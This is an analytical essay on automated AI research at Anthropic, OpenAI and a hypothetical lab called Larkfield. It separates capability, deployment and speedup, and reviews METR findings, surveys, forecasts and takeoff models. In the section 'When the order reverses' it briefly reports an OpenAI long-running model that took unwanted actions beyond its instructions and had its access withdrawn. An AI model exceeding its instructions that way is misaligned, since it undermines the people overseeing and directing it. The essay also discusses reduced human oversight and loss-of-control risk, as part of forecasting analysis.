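Real cases take longer. METR dates Anthropic's faster trend from about October 2025. In spring 2026, Todd could still reasonably attribute the jump in Anthropic's scores mostly to chance or other temporary causes. By November, METR had enough later models to conclude that the faster pace had probably lasted. The change was visible after about six months but took about a year to establish.

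A stricter standard lengthens the lag. At Larkfield, waiting for a gap of three standard errors would take almost eight months instead of five. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also considers a threshold that requires progress to be at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. By the end of those three months, a lab that just met the threshold would have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months.

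### From inside knowledge to public knowledge

Outsiders usually learn of a model after the lab has been using it for some time. Delaney and colleagues report that GPT-4 was in internal use for about six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. They give three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR had access, so OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that staff seem to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release. If progress runs at 28 index points a year, a six-week wait leaves outsiders about 3 points behind, and a six-month wait leaves them 14 points behind.

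The lag between capability and public release has no limit if a lab never releases the model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that labs would keep the original model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Delaney and colleagues give a plausible motive for keeping models internal: releasing a model that speeds up research would also help competitors.

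A lab can also know more about its pace than it publishes. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the private version that it was plausible the company exceeded that figure overall, although it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. Readers learned this only in November, when METR published its review. The review covered models as of 15 July, so outsiders waited sixteen weeks for an independent judgement on them.

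The news surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although six weeks before the news Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this lag therefore came from how people interpreted public evidence, not from a delay in releasing it.

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could learn of a change almost as soon as its staff do, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some. The public would learn of it sooner only if the lab let the evaluators publish their findings. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public's delay in learning of changes matters even if every released model is safe, because companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and because internal use shapes what they release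 next.

### When the order reverses

Partial automation can speed up progress long before any system could replace researchers. METR found roughly this at Anthropic, where the pace of progress doubled while AI was still mainly helping people. This effect can also make the capability arrive sooner. Suppose Larkfield's index has to rise by another 28 points before a model could do all the lab's research. At 14 points a year, that would take two years. If coding agents double the pace now, it would take one year, so the speedup would come a year before full capability and make it arrive a year sooner.

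A forecaster therefore cannot safely estimate when progress will speed up by adding a few months to the date when AI could do all the research. At Larkfield, that estimate would be more than a year too late.

A lab can also deploy a system before it is good enough. OpenAI's long-running model could solve hard, open-ended problems, but it took actions that nobody wanted, and the company had to withdraw access. Whether that model "could do the work" depends on whether the standard includes staying within its instructions. Larkfield might make a simpler mistake and let a model choose experiments when its staff would have chosen better ones. The lab might not notice for months, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Replacing the model with a better one would then speed up Larkfield's research without changing AI's share of the work.

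## Claims that shift from one meaning to another

People often infer capability, deployment or effect from evidence of one of the others, but that evidence is not enough on its own. Four of these inferences are common, and each needs a premise that people tend to leave out.

| Faulty step | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| AI could do the work, so it does | The lab has given AI the access, chips and permission it needs, and uses the results |
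| AI does much of the work, so progress is faster | That work was holding progress up |
| Progress is faster, so AI could run the research alone | AI could also do the part that people still do |
| Each researcher is ten times as fast, so the company is too | Everything the company waits for has sped up just as much |

Any of these premises may be true in a particular case, but someone has to check.

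### The missing premises in practice

Anthropic writes that companies with 100 staff are increasingly able to match the output of companies ten times their size. The claim is about what a company could do if each employee directed many agents, and Anthropic adds that the wider economy is still at an early stage of adopting today's models. A reader who mistakes the claim for a description of what companies already do would expect to find many firms running on a tenth of their former staff.

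Anthropic also argues from the amount of work AI does to the speed of progress. It says that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people could spend most of their time on that small part of the work, leave the rest to Claude, and so steer far more research than before. To support this, it says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run, and how fast. This premise supports the conclusion if labs are short of people to write and fix code, but counts against it if they are mainly short of chips.

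After METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, some readers concluded that AI would soon manage without researchers. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) infers that AI is much closer than people had believed to building its successors without human help. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. They may be right, but METR described AI that was mainly helping people. Toner and colleagues mention observers who compare AI tools in research to spreadsheets, which made accountants much faster without becoming able to run an accounts department.

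A faster pace brings full automation closer, but a forecaster can't conclude that it is close without estimating how far away it was. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research could be near full automation by the end of that year. These figures are better evidence than the pace because they concern who does the work. But Claude "leads" a task under human supervision, so even a share of 100% would not mean that the lab could do without its supervisors.

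People also make the opposite mistake of reasoning that because AI cannot yet run research alone, it cannot be speeding research up much. METR found this gap in the argument of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded, and Fortune (2026) noted that this was by the company's own metrics. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a researcher a few days. This is a capability definition, so a system could meet it even if nobody used it.

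Most of the evidence concerns use. Gear Live (2026) describes it as mainly about spending and volume, and notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The most widely repeated figure is that agents worked 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that this may sound like three extra researchers.

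OpenAI's wording makes it easier to misread runtime as a measure of research done. OpenAI first compares the agents' "runtime" with human labour, then reports 3.1 agent workdays "of effort". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses "effort" for both the agents' runtime and human labour. If OpenAI switched to a model that took twice as long over the same tasks, the figure would rise to 6.2 with no more research done.

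OpenAI also reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of task difficulty. This is much better evidence of capability. However, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 50 were unclear, the success rate would be 60% among the clear cases, but anywhere from 30% to 80% overall.

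"A few days" is the hardest part of the definition to verify. The longest tasks the announcement discusses would take a person four to eight hours. In October, agents completed only 35% of those without help, and the rate for tasks lasting several days was presumably lower.

None of this refutes the announcement, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. A few multi-day tasks that agents finished with a researcher's guidance would meet it. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that by August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were delegating a lot of well-defined work to agents, which succeeded more often than in January but still needed frequent help with longer tasks. OpenAI could support the claim about tasks lasting days by publishing a random sample of them, with the outcome of each and the help people gave.

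The announcement is weaker evidence about the speed of research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, although the name suggests one that replaces researchers. The company could therefore announce success in 2028 while people still direct all of its research.

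### From any help to full control

Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field as automation of AI research. They deliberately do not separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, because real projects mix the two in complicated ways. They use "full automation" for cases where AI drives the entire process. Others mean only full automation when they talk about automating AI research. Anthropic's term "recursive self-improvement" has a similar meaning, since it refers to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

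Two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether the sentence "By October 2026, Anthropic had automated its AI research" is true. It is true on the broad definition, assuming METR is right that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but false if it means that AI ran the whole process, because people were still choosing the goals.

The broad definition is practical because it lets an observer follow a gradual change without deciding, for each task, whether AI helped a person or replaced them. But it is very easy to meet. Under this definition, Larkfield has automated AI research if a code-completion tool saves each of its researchers an hour a week and they spend that hour on useful experiments.

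An argument goes wrong when its evidence fits only the broad meaning but the consequences it predicts depend on the narrow one. For example, someone might argue that AI companies have automated AI research, and that automated AI research could lead to a catastrophic loss of control, so the danger is already here. But Toner and colleagues associate some of the most extreme risks with putting AI fully in charge of developing its successors, which no company has done. The argument is still partly right, because they also expect partial automation to reduce human oversight and leave people less time to react, and they expect both problems to grow as AI does more of the work.

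### Staff who say they are twelve times as fast

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff answered informal polls with emoji reactions on the company's chat system, saying on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Meanwhile, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

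Both figures could be accurate. Suppose a project at Larkfield passes through three people, who each used to spend ten days on it. AI makes the programmer 20 times as fast and the data specialist 15 times as fast, but the third person mostly waits for training runs and gains nothing. Their average speedup is

(20 + 15 + 1) ÷ 3 = 12.

The project now takes about 11.2 days (0.5 + 0.7 + 10) instead of 30, so it goes only 2.7 times as fast, even though nobody has exaggerated.

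The two figures could also be compatible if AI made all research labour 12 times as fast, which is close to the factor of 10 that Cotra inferred from METR's findings. With the exponents from Redwood Research's model, and algorithms supplying 60% of progress, overall progress would be about 2.8 times as fast. If each improvement also needed 1.5 times as much research effort as before, because the lab had used up easier ideas, overall progress would be about twice as fast.

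Still, there are good reasons to think the staff overestimate their speedup. Speed can increase more than the value of the work, since someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take may need only two. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even these figures. It had also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic's survey mostly captured "vibes" and did not clearly correspond to any particular kind of speedup.

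An average can also hide very different answers. If nine people say AI makes them 3 times as fast and the tenth person says 93 times, the mean is 12. A milder example is an earlier survey of heavy users at Anthropic, which the pseudonymous writer wunan discusses. The median speedup users reported with Claude Opus 4.5 was 2, but the mean was over 3.

Anthropic's survey figures rise from 2 with Opus 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview and 12 by October, but they are not directly comparable. The first two are medians and the last is an average. The respondents also differed: heavy users first, then 130 research staff, then whoever responded to a chat message. The March survey was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, while the October polls were about "their own work", which may by then have shifted towards whatever AI does best.

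METR avoided some of these problems in its survey by asking the same people about several dates in the same words. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. They may have misremembered the past.

Outside estimates have been much lower than the staff's. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, while Anthropic's research staff had recently given a median estimate of 4. The gap may partly be due to a difference in models, because the staff were already using Mythos Preview and the outside estimate was made before that model was announced.

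### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant or what counted as code.

That autumn, people who checked the prediction came to opposite conclusions. The Information took it to mean all code and asked Claude to judge it, and Claude gave it an F. Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

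Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably applied the prediction to Anthropic alone and still judged it false. The post counted code that staff merge into shared projects and left out code that AI generates during its own training. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported an even narrower measure, the code of Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code. The Decoder later reported the Anthropic leadership's estimate, which included scripts and experimental code.

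| Code counted | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, in any company | Autumn 2025 | about 40% | The Information |
| Code in production, in any company | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | The Information |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | October 2025 | probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
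| Merged code of a minority of Anthropic's teams | October 2025 | about 90% | Redwood Research |
| One engineer's own code | January 2026 | 100% | Nolan |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments | June 2026 | more than 90% | The Decoder |

The 2025 figures are estimates, and the industry figures are Claude's reading of various surveys. But even exact figures would not have resolved the dispute. Suppose Larkfield merges 1,000 lines of code in a week, of which AI wrote 500, and runs 5,000 lines of one-off scripts, of which AI wrote 4,900. AI wrote 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code, so people can get the verdict they want on the prediction by choosing whether to count the scripts.

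Merged code at Anthropic seems the fairest measure, because it is closest to what people usually mean by the code engineers write. On that measure, the prediction missed its deadline, though perhaps not by long. Redwood Research expected AI to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after Amodei spoke. After fourteen months, Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of its merged code to Claude, a figure it considers conservative.

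In September 2025, Amodei complained about a different shift in meaning, saying people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. The complaint is fair, because the prediction was about the share of code, not jobs, and Amodei had said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. However, in the same remark Amodei put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%", and at 70% or 80% the prediction would have failed even as a claim about code.

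### Questions to ask about any such claim

Most of these disputes would shrink if whoever made the claim answered six questions:

- Could AI do the work, does it do the work, or has it sped up progress?
- Which work counts, and how does the claim weight it?
- What help did people give, and what do they still do themselves?
- Is the comparison with an earlier date, or with the same lab without AI?
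- Has a person sped up, or a project, or the whole company?
- Who judged the result, and what would have counted as failure?

The statement reported by AP, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaves most of these questions open. METR's assessment answers more of them. After seeing internal data, most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They also judged that AI was mainly helping people do the research and was probably causing most of the increase.

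## Which definition suits a forecast

Choosing a different definition can move a forecast of automated AI research by years, even if the forecaster's view of how AI will develop stays the same. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a new definition can easily "double or triple" the time until their median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening.

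Two people with the same expectations about AI progress can forecast different dates for automated AI research if they define it differently. In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy (AI alone makes some progress) within a couple of years, and thought it might already have happened. Cotra thought parity (losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people) would probably take another couple of years, and supremacy (people only slow the research down) up to a year more. If "a couple" means two, the forecast is about 2028 when automation is defined as adequacy, 2030 when it is defined as parity, and 2031 when it is defined as supremacy.

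The last gap is the shortest because Cotra expects AI at parity to do the work of millions of researchers and speed up progress enormously. If that is right, choosing between early milestones changes the forecast date more than choosing between late ones.

On a steady exponential trend, the effect of a higher threshold is easy to calculate. If a quantity doubles every D months, a threshold k times as high takes D × log₂ k months longer to reach. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough, instead of three years. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone saves about

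4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 months.

Kokotajlo had also cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Over ten doublings, that saves another 15 months.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known surveys, AI researchers estimate when AI will have a given capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. It defined an individual task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition allows for integration time but ignores whether any lab would want the system.

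Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Surveys in 2016 (reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) and 2022 had asked the same questions.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
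|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap of 69 years in the last survey is strange, because a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but suggest that people may have answered the occupations question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instruction. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher.

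Even with the same definition, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. People implied a 50% chance of all tasks being feasible in 34 years when they gave probabilities for given years, but in 17 years when they gave years for given probabilities.

A forecast also depends on what share of tasks AI must be able to do. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave a 50% chance that it could do 90% within 25 years and a 50% chance that it could do 99% within 50 years. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. Similarly, a forecast for "all" of AI research might depend mostly on a few tasks that are hard to automate.

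These dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, researchers expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median date for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2047 forecast for all tasks, partly because the question left out physical work and the respondents already expected fast progress.

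### Current forecasts, sorted by what they predict

Fist and colleagues cite statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei as estimates of full automation by 2028, but Altman and Amodei were predicting different things.

| Forecast | Date | Sense | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025: OpenAI has a "true automated researcher" | March 2028 | Capability | How much people direct it |
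| Amodei, January 2026: one generation of AI autonomously builds the next | Perhaps January 2027 to January 2028 | Deployment | Whether progress speeds up |
| Todd, November 2026: Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly automates it | Mid-2027, then end of 2027 | Deployment | How much the supervisors contribute |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Capability | Whether a lab would replace its staff |

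OpenAI could meet its goal while people still supervised the system, but Amodei's forecast requires AI to build its successor autonomously. Amodei's earlier date is therefore for the more demanding milestone. Neither forecast includes a date for faster progress.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wants more precise ones, with intermediate milestones that people could check sooner. Greenblatt had to define Anthropic's "powerful AI" before estimating that it had about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

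Extrapolating from Anthropic's data requires choosing a curve as well as a threshold. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 90% in November 2027 and 99% in January 2028. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off near 100%, reaches 90% in January 2027 and 99% around the end of May. Here the choice of curve changes the date by eight to ten months, while the choice between 90% and 99% changes it by two to four.

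Lifland and colleagues also used several kinds of evidence to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028. The runs of the forecasters' main model that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect had a median of February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic.

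### One forecast in two versions

In January 2025, a commenter on an online forum separated these senses well. The commenter described AI that could automate most of a research engineer's job at an AI company and give the company's researchers a labour multiplier of at least ten. They gave a 20% chance that this speedup would be in place by January 2027, and about 25% if the forecast allowed some time for people to adopt the AI.

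The 25% is the probability that the company has the capability by the deadline, and the 20% is the probability that it has also rolled it out. Together they imply an 80% chance (20 ÷ 25) that the rollout would be finished by the deadline if the capability had arrived by then. If the chance of having the capability was rising by one to two percentage points a month near the deadline, the five-point difference implies an expected lag of roughly two and a half to five months.

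The commenter also had to explain which speedup the forecast meant. A critic objected that compute and good judgement limit AI research, so faster engineering might at most double its pace. The commenter replied that the forecast was about labour, not overall progress. The critic accepted the distinction but still expected AI to no more than roughly double the contribution of labour, so the two now disagreed about the same quantity.

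With a month left, it is unclear whether the speedup has happened. Cotra inferred from METR's findings a labour multiplier of about 10 at Anthropic, while Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect implies a multiplier of only about 4, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Adding a lag to a capability date

To turn a capability date into a deployment date, a forecaster has to add a lag, and both are uncertain. Suppose Larkfield's model will be able to run the lab's research in 6, 12 or 36 months, with equal probability. The lab will then need 1, 3 or 18 months to hand the work over, again with equal probability. If the lag does not depend on when the capability arrives, these nine totals, in months, are equally likely:

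| | Lag of 1 | Lag of 3 | Lag of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable in 6 | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Capable in 12 | 13 | 15 | 30 |
| Capable in 36 | 37 | 39 | 54 |

The median deployment date is month 24. Adding the median capability date, month 12, to the median lag, 3 months, gives month 15, but only four of the nine deployment dates are that early. The sum of the medians is too early because a long delay at either stage adds far more time than a quick result saves. Averages do add up, with an average capability date of month 18, an average lag of 7.3 months and an average deployment date of month 25.3.

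For a forecast with a deadline, the calculation is

P(deployed by T) = sum over c of P(capable at c) × P(lag ≤ T − c).

Larkfield has a 67% chance of having the capability within 24 months, but only a 56% chance of having deployed it by then.

The medians do add up if the lab adopts quickly when the capability comes early and slowly when it comes late, because the only possible totals are then 7, 15 and 54. But a lab caught unprepared by an early breakthrough might instead take the longest to adopt it.

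A law could also prevent deployment. Replacing the lag of 18 months with "never" raises the median total from 24 months to 37 and leaves no meaningful average. A forecaster who thinks a ban is possible should therefore state its probability separately instead of accounting for it with a longer lag.

This method does not work for the effect date, which can come before the capability date.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

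Dates defined by capability are the easiest to forecast from trends, because evaluators can run similar tests on successive models. In the 2025 survey by AI Futures Project, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, which depends on how much people use AI. This is modest evidence that capability is easier to predict than adoption.

Capability forecasts still went wrong, usually by being too cautious. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best model would score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed, though later sets could be harder. Cotra forecast software engineering ability in January 2026 and soon found the forecasts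 much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence. Tests can also stop being informative. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic became less confident that its research had not yet doubled in speed, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

Deployment dates depend more on what people decide. Lifland and colleagues say that their forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for one. If governments or labs listened, the date could turn out wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly. Amodei forecasts that AI will build its successor, and his company, Anthropic, can help bring that about or delay it. A deployment forecast is therefore most useful when it gives one date if nobody intervenes and another if a named policy takes effect.

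Effect dates matter most to people who need to know how quickly new dangers or benefits will arrive, but they proved hard to forecast in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. If algorithms supply 60% of progress, that range corresponds to a labour multiplier of about 1.5 to 2.1 under the exponents in Redwood Research's model. METR's findings imply an overall speedup of roughly 1.6 to 1.7, and therefore a labour multiplier of about 3.5 to 4.

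Greenblatt had not been especially pessimistic about what AI could do. In spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote on the Redwood Research blog that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check. In the same post, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A forecaster can therefore expect very capable AI and still underestimate its effect on progress.

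The timing may explain part of the miss. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. On those figures, Greenblatt's range was right in the spring and too low by the autumn. Greenblatt also wrote on the Redwood Research blog in April that a fourfold labour multiplier at Anthropic was very unlikely, and that too could have been correct at the time.

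A much later forecast was no more accurate. In August, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. Because that was only three months away, much of the error probably came from misjudging how fast labs were already progressing.

Greenblatt's forecast may still have been right. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of that rise, the multiplier is about 1.3 (1.4 ÷ 1.08), at the top of Greenblatt's range. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which would make the multiplier lower. Most of METR's team thought a doubling more likely, so the forecast was probably too low. Even so, an effect forecast should specify the measure, the baseline and a date, well after the predicted event, for judging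 it.

An early effect can also change other forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's model gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report, Kokotajlo and the other forecasters all expected one in 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise treats the report as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, which full automation doesn't guarantee.

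## What takeoff models take as input

To estimate whether automated research would lead to superintelligence, forecasters use takeoff models, which calculate how fast AI improves once it does part of the research. All of these models contain a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Some represent automation as the share of research tasks AI does, some start from the day AI can do all of them, and some use a multiplier on the pace of progress. Entering the wrong kind of number can make the forecast date wrong by months or years.

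### The feedback loop

One equation describes the loop in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the human research staff, f is the share of research tasks that AI does, and C is compute. The term L / (1 − f) is the bottleneck formula with instantaneous AI, so with f = 0.9, 100 researchers do as much work as 1,000 would without AI. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra compute speed up research, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort is constant, efficiency rises by the same percentage every year when β = 0, while the percentage halves each time efficiency doubles when β = 1.

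Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever its algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to S. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by S^α, while the harder ideas divide it by S^β. The outcome depends on

r = α ÷ β.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same test, and explains that r also depends on how much researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. If α is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next ones take:

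| r | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, which is impossible. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* therefore treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, though nobody knows where. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that one well-known model has a default limit of a trillion-fold improvement in software efficiency, while the limit in GATE, Epoch AI's model of the wider economy, is 10,000-fold.

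### Starting from a share of tasks

The model with the trillionfold limit comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In it, the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. AI then speeds up work on both software and chips, which raises effective compute further. Davidson counts a task as one AI can do if AI could do it profitably after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This definition includes some integration time, but the model has no separate delay for adopting AI. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

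METR's model applies the same idea to AI research alone. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. METR guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a thousand times as much effective compute under the model's fastest assumptions and more than 200 million times as much under its slowest. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research.

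METR describes f both as the share of tasks that are "automatable" and as the share that are automated, and the equation uses one number for both. In this model, labs therefore adopt AI as soon as it is good enough.

The loop is also weaker than under full automation, because people still do some of the work. On METR's curve, the labour term works out as

L / (1 − f) = L × (1 + (E/E₀)^v),

where E is effective compute, E₀ is the level at which AI does half the tasks, and v is between about 0.24 and 0.67. Even when AI does nearly everything, doubling effective compute multiplies labour by only 1.2 to 1.6. Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles it.

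METR deliberately chose cautious assumptions, which already look too cautious for Anthropic. In the model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year (5 from algorithms × 2.6 from chips). Ten months at that rate would make AI's help in November 2026 equivalent to having between 1.6 and 5.2 times the staff, before counting any acceleration. METR's later findings at Anthropic imply a labour multiplier of about 4 on a low estimate and 10 on Cotra's. A labour multiplier has a larger effect than increasing staff by the same factor.

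### Starting from full automation

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and leaves out the years of partial automation before that. Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether progress would then accelerate. They estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, they cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image recognition systems of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 24 months, r would be 24 ÷ 15, or 1.6.

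Eth and Davidson conclude from several such comparisons that r is probably above 1, in which case fully automated research could produce dramatically better AI within months. But labs' compute for experiments also grew in those years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may be due to the extra compute.

One argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whether this is right can determine whether progress fades or accelerates. Take α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.65, which are near the middle of METR's ranges. If each experiment always needs the same amount of compute, r is 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.3, and progress fades. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as algorithms improve, the usable amount of experiment compute also grows with S. Then r is (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 0.65, or about 1.4, and progress accelerates even without new chips.

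These analyses also need a starting speed. *How quick and big* defines this as the jump in the pace of software progress when a lab first *deploys* fully capable AI. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that the jump might be tenfold, but places it at the point when AI *could* fully automate the research. The two starting points coincide only if the lab deploys the AI immediately.

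### Starting from a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany the AI 2027 scenario. They first estimated how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware, then divided that time by a "progress multiplier", their name for the algorithmic multiplier.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone, people only | Median date |
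|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

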